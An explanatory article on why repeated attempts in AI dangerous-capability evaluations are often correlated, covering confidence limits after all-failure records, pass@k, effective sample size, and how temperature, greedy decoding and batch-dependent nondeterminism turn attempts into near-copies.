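# Why repeated attempts in AI capability tests are often not independent, and how to vary them

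## Why does it matter whether repeated attempts are independent?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out a task that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. Developers and government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these evaluations. Testers usually let the model try each task several times, because it can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. One success shows that the model can do the task. If every attempt fails, the testers may want to argue that the model can't do it, and a developer may then use that conclusion in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about offensive cyber capabilities.

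How strongly repeated failures suggest that a model can't do a task depends on how many there are and how much each one adds to the others. Sixty failures can be strong evidence, but if they are near-copies of a single failure, they provide little more evidence than that one.

### What happens in one attempt

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The temperature setting controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, two runs from the same prompt can diverge at any token. Because each token affects the probabilities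 of later ones, a small early difference can lead to a very different plan.

An agent is a model that can act through tools. A program called the scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools and returns the results of its actions. In a network test, the model might write a command that lists the machines it can reach. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model uses that output to write its next command. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, stops, or uses up its budget.

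Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. An attempt, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one complete run of a model on a task, from the first prompt to the scored result. Its trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results. The protocol is everything the testers fix before an attempt starts: the model, sampling settings, prompt, scaffold, tools, environment and budget. A condition is one particular choice of those settings, such as one prompt with one scaffold.

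### Ten attempts at a simulated network

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

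The three successes show that Mythos Preview can finish the test under that protocol, whether or not its ten attempts were independent. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also had ten attempts each with the same budget. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, so all twenty of those attempts failed.

Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of success for the others. If each attempt under the protocol succeeds with probability p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. A model with a true success rate of 30%, the rate Mythos Preview showed, would fail ten independent attempts in a row only 2.8% of the time. A model with a true rate of 10% would do so 35% of the time.

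To turn this into a limit, testers look for the value of p at which an unbroken series of failures becomes improbable enough to rule that value out. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten failures the limit is 26%, so even if the attempts were fully independent, Claude Opus 4.6's record would be compatible with a success rate of about one in four on the attack.

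The "95%" means that, if attempts are independent, the calculated limit will fall below the true p at most 5% of the time, whatever p is. Saying that p has a 95% chance of lying under the limit is a different claim, which would also need an assumption about how plausible each value of p was before the test. A lower confidence level gives a lower limit from the same data. The worked example in *REIN* (2026), a paper on the reliability of model answers, uses 16 failures and 90% confidence, which gives a limit of 13.4%. At 95% confidence, the same 16 failures give 17%.

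Once n reaches a few dozen, the limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this result in medical statistics in 1983, and Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. Testers need 299 clean results to rule out a harm rate of 1% with no more than a 5% chance of error. Kaur specifies that the trials must be approximately independent.

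Published evaluations often use far fewer attempts per task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes a small audit of developers' documents. In one Gemini report, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in N attempts, with N between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. An Anthropic result in the audit used 30 attempts per task. The limit would be 9.5% after 30 independent failures and 45% after five. The paper cautions against entering such counts directly as independent trials in its calculation of how many tests an assurance claim needs.

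### Sixty failures, or six, or one

Suppose testers run a model sixty times on one task and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 4.9%, and the testers can fairly report that the model succeeds less than one time in twenty under their protocol.

Now suppose that the sixty attempts are really six, each copied ten times. A copy fails whenever its original fails, so the chance of sixty failures is the chance that six attempts fail, (1 − p)^6. The testers therefore have to use n = 6 in the formula, which raises the limit to 39%. If all sixty are copies of one attempt, n is 1 and the limit is 95%, so the sixty failures rule out only success rates above 95%.

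| Make-up of the 60 failures | Independent attempts | 95% upper limit on p | Chance of 60 failures if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 60 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Six attempts, ten copies of each | 6 | 39% | 53% |
| Sixty copies of one attempt | 1 | 95% | 90% |

The last column shows that a model that succeeds at the task one time in ten would almost never fail all sixty independent attempts, but would more often than not fail every attempt in the copied series.

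Identical attempts are the extreme case of dependence. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, notes that identical prompts with fixed sampling settings can yield strongly correlated trajectories, especially when sampling is close to deterministic. It suggests replacing the nominal number of attempts with a smaller "effective" number. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) likewise treats repeated attempts at one problem as a cluster. The correlation can come from the sampling settings, from a shared prompt or environment, or from an agent's habit of opening in the same way, and these sources differ in how much they reduce the effective number of attempts. None of them can be detected from the number of attempts alone. As *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) puts it, independence is "an assumption to justify, not a property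 conferred by counting more tests".

A faulty task has much the same effect as copying. If the scoring program rejects every correct solution, testers learn no more from the hundredth failure than from the first. Anthropic advises that when one of the strongest models scores zero across many attempts, such as a hundred, the cause is most often a broken task rather than an incapable agent. This is a rule of thumb from one developer's experience, written for teams building products, but it applies even more strongly to a safety argument that relies on scores of zero.

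AISI saw a milder version of this problem when Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). AISI warned against concluding that the model is weak at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT sections. When all attempts end at the same early obstacle, they provide a good deal of evidence about whether the model can get past that obstacle, but very little about whether it could complete the later steps.

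Even independent attempts set a limit on capability only for the protocol used, including its token budget and model version. AISI expected better results with more than 100 million tokens per attempt, because performance was still rising at that limit. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. These results do not disprove the earlier failures, because the model had changed, but they show that a claim of inability can become outdated within a month.

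A shared feature of the setup can also raise success rates. AISI's hardest simulation as of December 2026, "Zero Energy", is a network with stronger defences and no planted route of attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines. The 23 successes are good evidence of how the models perform with that access, but AISI could not have learned from more runs of the same kind how they would perform if they had to compromise the outer machines first.

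### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who can try again after a failure needs only one success, so testers often report coverage, also written pass@k: the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts it follows from the same reasoning as the limit. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for complete attempts at a task made of several milestones, where p is the product of the success probabilities at each milestone. Setting pass@n to 95% and solving for p gives the upper limit on p after a "clean sheet", the paper's term for a record with no successes.

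A small chance of success per attempt (p) matters because the number of attempts (k) can be large. Sixty independent failures do not rule out a success rate of just under 4.9%. At that rate, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 1%, the chance would still be 63%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grows in practice. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from several models in mathematics and programming. They also gave an agent up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults, counting each full trajectory as one attempt. The share of faults it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

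The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from N attempts at a problem, that contain at least one success. With AISI's three successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every k up to N, whether N is 10 or 10,000. That zero describes only the attempts already made. The upper limit on the success rate shows what might still be possible, but calculating it requires assuming that the attempts are independent.

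The p in the formula applies to a single task, and an average over many tasks cannot replace it. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, a small model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each. Putting that average into the formula predicts coverage of 86% after 10,000 attempts, but the measured coverage was 7.1%. The model solved a few of the problems after enough attempts but never solved most of them, and the average doesn't show this difference.

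### Which way the error runs

If the attempts are copies of each other, both formulas give wrong results, in opposite directions. For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success, but ten copies of one attempt give only a 30% chance. Testers who know the single-attempt success rate and assume independence will overstate what the model achieves through repetition, which errs on the side of caution.

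When every attempt in a series fails, the testers do not know p and are trying to set an upper limit on it. Wrongly assuming that the attempts are independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so the limit comes out too low. In the example of six attempts copied ten times, the testers would report a limit of 4.9% when the data support one no lower than 39%, and they might clear a model that succeeds one time in four. An attacker has no reason to repeat the same attempts, and by changing the instructions or the tools after each failure may get much closer to independent attempts than the testers did.

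Outcomes alone don't show whether attempts were independent. AISI's ten attempts, with three successes and seven failures, can't all have been copies of one attempt, because exact copies would have had the same outcome. But sixty failures could come from sixty independent attempts by an incapable model, or from one unlucky attempt by a fairly capable model and 59 copies of it. To tell these cases apart, testers have to check the protocol and the trajectories.

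## How can attempts depend on one another when each uses fresh random numbers?

Suppose testers fix the task, the prompt and the rest of the protocol, and the program draws new random numbers for each attempt. If nothing passes from one attempt to another, the attempts are independent, and the chance that all n fail is exactly (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. The results may still be weak evidence of what the model can do, because p is measured with only one prompt, one scaffold and one set of sampling settings.

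People often use "not independent" for two separate problems. One is copying or carry-over between attempts, which makes the formula wrong. The other is a shared condition, or sampling from a narrow range of outputs, which leaves the formula correct but limits what its result applies to.

### Four ways a series of failures can mislead

Some attempts may be copies rather than new draws. The program may reuse the same random choices, or a server may return a stored answer instead of running the model. Twenty copies of a failure provide no more evidence than one, and copying can happen without the testers' knowledge. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, sending five separate requests per problem and prompt, and checked for dependence. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between requests numbered one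 to five, and neighbouring requests agreed no more often than others. Neither check could have detected a stored response that the provider served all five times, but such copying would produce near-perfect agreement between runs, which only Qwen-Turbo came close to.

A shared condition is a single prompt, scaffold or environment used in every attempt. If twenty attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate under that condition is 14%, but the result sets no limit on the rate under any other condition. If the prompt happens to trigger a refusal, the model may fail a thousand times and the testers will still have learned almost nothing about its skill.

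Carry-over means that one attempt changes the circumstances of another. Suppose an agent that succeeds 20% of the time from a fresh start locks an account whenever it fails, and nobody unlocks it. After one failure, the other nineteen attempts are hopeless, so the chance of twenty failures is 80%. For independent attempts it would be 1.2%. To see what the failures still bound, write p₁ for the first attempt's chance of success, p₂ for the second's if the first has failed, and so on. Then

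chance that all n attempts fail = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The usual limit of 14% applies to an average of these chances of success over the run of failures (strictly, one minus the geometric mean of the failure probabilities). It doesn't apply to a fresh attempt when earlier failures make success harder. When earlier failures make success easier, for example because the agent leaves useful notes behind, the limit also holds for a fresh attempt. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends recording the order of the tests and how the system was reset, which testers would need to know to look for carry-over.

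In concentrated sampling, the attempts are independent draws from a narrow distribution. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ran each of 19 tasks ten times. Their sequences of tool calls scored 0.87 for consistency on average, while the details they passed to the tools, such as search queries and date formats, scored 0.69. An agent like this can produce sixty attempts that differ in wording but follow much the same plan. If all sixty fail, the 4.9% limit on its success rate at those settings is still valid. But suppose the agent chooses the only workable plan in one attempt out of 500. Its success rate at those settings is tiny, but adding a sentence to the prompt that points to that plan might make it succeed nearly every time.

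### One prompt or twenty

A shared condition, such as the prompt, can matter a lot. Suppose half the prompts testers might plausibly write for a task give the model no chance of success, and the other half give it a 20% chance per attempt. The average success rate across prompts is then 10%.

The testers choose one prompt at random and use it for twenty attempts. If the prompt is useless, which happens half the time, every attempt fails. If it is useful, all twenty fail with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%. The overall chance of twenty failures is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.012, or 0.51.

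If they choose a new prompt at random for every attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability 10%, independently of the rest, and all twenty fail with probability 0.9^20, or 0.12. Schemes in between give results in between:

| Prompts chosen | Attempts per prompt | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.12 |

The twenty attempts under one prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed. Before anyone knows which sort of prompt it is, they are correlated, because a success on the first attempt would show that the prompt is useful and raise the chance of success on the second from 10% to 20%. Statisticians call such attempts "conditionally independent". Whether the correlation matters depends on whether the testers want to know about that prompt or about prompts in general.

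Twenty failures under one prompt raise the chance that the prompt is useless from 50% to 99%, but they provide no evidence about the prompts that the testers did not choose. Making more attempts under the same prompt does not help. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is still 0.50 under a single prompt, compared with about 0.00003 when each attempt uses a separately chosen prompt. Suppose testers make sixty attempts under one randomly chosen prompt and, if all of them fail, report that the average success rate across prompts is below 4.9%. That report would be false, since the average is 10%. The testers would have about a 50% chance of making it, although a 95% limit should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

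### The effective number of attempts

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, because members of one household tend to give similar answers. Their standard correction, which *When More Sampling Hurts* applies to language models, converts n correlated attempts into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the intraclass correlation, which measures how well the result of one attempt predicts the result of another in the same group. It equals the variance of the success rate between groups divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. In the two-prompt example, each prompt's attempts form a group. The variance is 0.01 and m(1 − m) is 0.09, so r is about 0.11.

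Twenty attempts under one prompt then count as 6.4 independent ones, and a hundred count as 8.3. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is 9 in this case.

Putting the effective number of attempts into the formula for a series of failures gives wrong answers. A hundred attempts under one prompt count as 8.3 effective attempts, so at an average success rate of 10%, the formula gives the chance that all fail as 0.9^8.3, or 0.42. The true value is 0.50. For five attempts, the formula gives 0.69 when the true value is 0.66. For twenty, it gives 0.51, which happens to be right. As the number of attempts grows, the formula's result tends towards 0.39 while the true value stays at 0.50.

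The effective number describes how precisely the share of successes estimates the average rate, which depends only on the mean and variance of the success rates. The chance of no successes depends on their whole distribution, especially on how many of them are zero or close to it. Bay and Yearick's *When More Sampling Hurts* therefore applies the correction only to the share of successes and treats coverage separately. It also gives the exact chance that every attempt fails when success rates follow a Beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. If that distribution has the same mean of 0.1 and the same r of 0.11 as the two-prompt example, a hundred attempts under one prompt all fail with probability 0.11. Two situations with the same mean, correlation and effective number of attempts can therefore differ by more than a factor of four in how often a hundred attempts all fail.

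Bay and Yearick prove that when attempts share a hidden success rate that varies, complete failure is always more likely than it would be for independent attempts with the same average. The direction of the error is therefore certain, but the size of the correction is harder to know. A record with no successes can't be used to estimate r, because its results don't vary.

### Correlations of 0.40 and 0.0007 from the same data

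In June 2026, Bay and Yearick estimated correlations from answers released by researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The answers came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about one billion parameters. The release contained five separate sessions, and in every session the model answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times at temperature 0.8.

With all the problems pooled, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.401. The correlation within problems was only about 0.0007, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. This second estimate came from how much a problem's success rate varied between sessions, after subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce.

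Both figures are correct, because they answer different questions. The model got about 27% of answers right. If someone picks a problem at random and sees the model solve it once, the problem is probably one of the easier ones, and with a pooled correlation of 0.40 the chance that the next attempt succeeds rises to 56%. After a failure it falls to 16%. But for someone who already knows how often the model solves that problem, one more result tells them almost nothing about the next. The pooled correlation combines the two effects:

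r = r_b + (1 − r_b) r_w

In this formula, r_b is the correlation from differences in difficulty between problems, and r_w is the correlation remaining within a problem. Since r_b is 0.402 and r_w is 0.0007, nearly all of the pooled correlation comes from differences in difficulty.

The choice between the two correlations matters a great deal for a test of one task, because using the pooled correlation would discard nearly all of the evidence. For estimating the success rate on one problem, 256 attempts count as about 217 independent ones under the within-problem correlation, but would count as only 2.5 under the pooled correlation.

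The attempts were independent but far from diverse. For the median problem, the 256 answers were as concentrated as if the model had chosen with equal probability among about thirteen. Bay and Yearick calculate this figure from the share of attempts that gave each answer, so a rare answer adds very little to it. The zero-success formula uses the number of independent attempts, which is still 256. If all 256 attempts at a problem fail, the upper limit on the success rate at those settings is 1.2%, however often the model repeated the same wrong answers. Using 13 instead would wrongly raise the limit to 21%.

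### Which question a correlation answers

Published studies often report high correlations between repeated model outputs, and most of these correlations are pooled. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with ten ratings per item at temperature 0.7. On the main part of their benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

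The paper presents the correlation between repeated ratings as evidence that they are not independent draws around a stable rate for each item. Its statistical model doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it gives each item its own acceptance rate and treats the ratings as independent once that rate is fixed. The measured correlation therefore reflects how much the rates differ between items, and ten ratings in a single series could not separate that from a real link between draws. The correlation is a good reason not to treat ten ratings of 150 items as 1,500 independent observations, but it doesn't show that the tenth rating of an item was a near-copy of the first.

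Agents produce similar figures. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, four agents attempted each of their tasks three times, and the correlations between attempts ranged from 0.45 for a GPT model to 0.69 for a Gemini model. These correlations, too, partly reflect differences between tasks.

Zhou and colleagues show that whether the spread in difficulty counts as error depends on the estimand, the quantity an analysis sets out to estimate. If the 99 programming problems stand for a larger population of problems, a different selection would have given a different score, and repeated runs cannot reduce that uncertainty. If the question is only how well a model does on these 99 problems, the only uncertainty comes from the model's random sampling, which more runs do reduce.

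For GPT-4.1 under one of the two prompts, the 95% interval was 18.2 percentage points wide for the wider population of problems and 4.1 points wide for the fixed benchmark. Treating all 495 runs as independent gave an interval 8.6 points wide, which is wrong for both purposes. The correlations in this study ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the models in its summary, at a fairly low temperature of 0.3.

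A dangerous-capability test usually concerns a particular task, so differences in difficulty between tasks are no reason to discount repeated attempts at it. Whether differences between prompts matter likewise depends on what testers are claiming, and they don't matter if the claim is only that the model fails with the prompt used. But if testers claim that it would fail with any reasonable prompt, those differences are the main source of uncertainty, and running the same prompt again doesn't reduce it.

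### What one small model cannot show

A correlation of 0.0007 suggests that ordinary random sampling introduces little dependence, but the experiment left few other ways for dependence to arise. The model wrote a single answer to each problem, with no files or accounts through which one attempt might affect another, and all five sessions used the same sampling settings. Bay and Yearick left different temperatures and prompts to future work. Their result gives no reason to assume that attempts by an agent in a shared test environment are equally independent.

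Some direct evidence exists for agents, though it is much less precise. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has published records of tens of thousands of agent runs. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used these records to test whether runs launched together in a batch are more alike than runs launched at different times. He considers correlation within a batch the most plausible reason for independence to fail in agent evaluations, with causes such as shared infrastructure and near-deterministic sampling. For each task, he compared how often two runs from the same batch both succeeded with how often two runs from different batches did.

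The extra correlation within a batch was −0.037 in METR's newer data release (95% interval −0.182 to 0.087) and 0.008 in the older one (−0.111 to 0.120). Both estimates are close to zero, but in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected it only 5% to 13% of the time. With a correlation that large, sixty attempts would estimate a success rate less precisely than nine independent ones. The comparison also can't detect correlation caused by something all batches share, such as the prompt.

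*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The number of successes per task correlated at 0.92 between sessions. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and succeeded in all eight on ten others. Differences between tasks explain this pattern well, and there is no sign of a session effect, although two sessions are too few to rule out a small one.

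These comparisons all kept the condition fixed, so they don't measure how much a shared prompt or scaffold hides.

### From one condition to what the model can do

A series of failures most directly supports a narrow claim. The limit in *REIN* applies to the probability that the model in its current state solves the tested prompt, and the paper adds that zero successes do not mark the true boundary of what the model knows. A safety case usually needs a broader claim, because an attacker can write a different prompt.

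Choosing a new prompt for each attempt lets testers draw conclusions about more than one prompt, provided they can say which prompts they are sampling from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as a random sample only if they all measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and scoring. Error from the choice of prompt then shrinks as testers average over more variants. The effects of temperature, model and scoring method shrink only if testers repeat the evaluation with other choices. Otherwise, the paper recommends reporting how sensitive the result is to them.

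Even then, the failures only put an upper limit on the average success rate across prompts, and capability depends on the best prompt someone could find. Suppose 4% of plausible prompts make the model succeed every time and the rest never work. There would be a 9% chance that sixty attempts, each with a randomly chosen prompt, all failed, so sixty failures could not rule this out at the usual 5% cut-off. An attacker who tried a hundred prompts would have a 98% chance of finding one that works, and could then use it as often as they liked.

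For tasks with several steps, averages can mislead in another way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a case in which one hidden factor makes all the attempts in a campaign succeed or all of them fail. If the factor is favourable 10% of the time, tests of two milestones, each from a fresh start, will show a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance that the model completes both milestones in two attempts, but the true chance is 10%. Their method therefore requires that the chance of success at each milestone never exceed the measured rate, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Tests from prepared starting points can't establish that this holds in deployment.

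## When do temperature, seeds and caches turn attempts into copies?

Attempts become copies when the software that runs the model makes the same choices each time. A low temperature, a reused seed or a cache of earlier answers can cause this.

### How temperature changes the odds

Before each new token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The program running the model converts the scores into probabilities. If T is the temperature and zᵢ is the score of token i, then

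probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + e^(z₃/T) + …)

The sum under the line runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance and their scores differ by 2. At temperature T, the less likely one has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(2/T)). At temperature 1, this is 12%. At temperature 0.2, dividing by T widens the gap from 2 to 10, and the probability falls to 0.005%, or about one in 22,000 draws.

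An attempt contains many such choices. If q is the probability of the less likely token, two attempts make the same choice with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q). Raising this to the power of 20 gives the chance that they agree on twenty such choices in a row:

| Temperature | Chance of the less likely token | Chance that two attempts agree on all 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 7.6% | 4.9% |
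| 0.5 | 1.8% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.005% | 99.8% |

In real text, many tokens are almost certain at any temperature, while choices between tokens with nearly equal scores remain uncertain even at low temperatures. If two tokens' scores differ by only 0.1, the less likely one is still chosen 38% of the time at temperature 0.2. How similar the attempts are therefore depends on the model and the task, but testers can get near-copies even at temperatures above zero.

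### What a greedy failure shows

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that at temperature zero the sampling formula would divide by zero, so the software switches to greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling. In principle, every attempt from the same prompt then produces the same text, so if sixty attempts fail, 59 of them are copies of the first.

That one failure is also unrepresentative of the model's behaviour. Suppose the first token decides which plan an agent follows, and at temperature 1 the agent picks a hopeless plan 55% of the time and a workable one 45%. If the workable plan always succeeds, the agent succeeds in 45% of attempts at that temperature. With greedy decoding it never succeeds, because it picks the hopeless plan every time.

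The 95% limit for sixty copies of one attempt holds only if the original was a random draw, and a greedy attempt is not random. Suppose a model has thirty possible openings, and the only one that fails is the most likely, with a 4% chance. The model would succeed in 96% of ordinary attempts and fail every greedy one. A greedy failure therefore sets no useful limit on the success rate at other temperatures. Conversely, greedy decoding will make a model look perfectly reliable if its most likely plan works.

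### Why temperature zero still varies

In practice, attempts at temperature zero often differ because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces how such differences reach a model's text. A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its cores. The server processes several requests together as a batch. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split one sum between several cores to keep them all in use, then add the parts together. The order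 of the additions therefore depends on how many requests the server is handling, so other users' traffic can change the last digits of one user's scores.

Usually the top token stays the same. But when the top two scores are close, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The two texts can then diverge further from that token on.

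In ordinary text generation, the same request can get different answers because the server processes it together with other users' requests, which a single user can't predict. He and colleagues reject the common explanation that the differences come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. They repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. A server that receives exactly the same requests together will also give exactly the same answers.

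The team gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The team then switched to routines that add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation. These routines are slower, though. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 short requests, compared with 26 seconds normally.

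Changing the batch size doesn't always change the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a test of one prompt on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, run alone and in four batches. Only the batch of eight identical prompts gave a different answer, starting at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts and a mixed batch of 128 gave the same answer as the prompt run alone. The test shows that batch size can change a greedy answer, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often.

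Hardware can also change the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that results varied between them. Storing numbers in a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits than the 16-bit formats it also tested, removed almost all of the variation in the top token's probability. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on a server, name changing batch sizes as the largest source of variation.

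### Temperature zero in 60,000 coding attempts

An agent's attempt can contain many model outputs and tool results, so a small difference can grow more than it could in a single answer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result.

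They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each ran in two scaffolds. The researchers wrote nano-agent, which is minimal. R2E-Gym has more features, and DeepSWE's developers had used it to train their model. The researchers ran each combination of model and scaffold on the whole benchmark ten times at the model's suggested temperature and ten times at zero, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

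The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between the ten runs:

| Model (suggested temperature) | Scaffold | At suggested temperature | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
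| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the suggested temperature, so the ten temperature-zero runs in each row of the table were not all exact copies. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks at temperature zero, depending on the run. Across all twelve configurations, at both temperatures, the gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

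Repeated attempts at temperature zero also solved new tasks. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks per attempt, but it solved about 60% at least once in five attempts. This gain of 24.9 points was the largest such gain in the study. The attempts were clearly not all copies, although rounding may not be the only reason. Tools can return different output or take different amounts of time, and the experiment did not separate these effects from variation in the model itself. Devstral-2 also ran on its developer's hosted service, where the researchers could not control the other traffic.

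Attempts stayed identical for longer at temperature zero. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median position of the first token that differed between two attempts was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the median rose from 9 to 32. Even at temperature zero, the first difference usually came within the first 1% of the trajectory. An early difference may only be a change of wording, so it doesn't prove that two attempts followed different plans.

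In one case, a change of wording did lead to opposite results. Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, handles lists split into pages. Two attempts at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one attempt and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first attempt, it then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often noise changes the outcome.

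For a test of dangerous capabilities, the most worrying result is that DeepSWE's average success rate fell at temperature zero, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. Both drops are far too large to be chance. Testers who used only temperature zero would have underestimated its success rate by between a third and almost a half.

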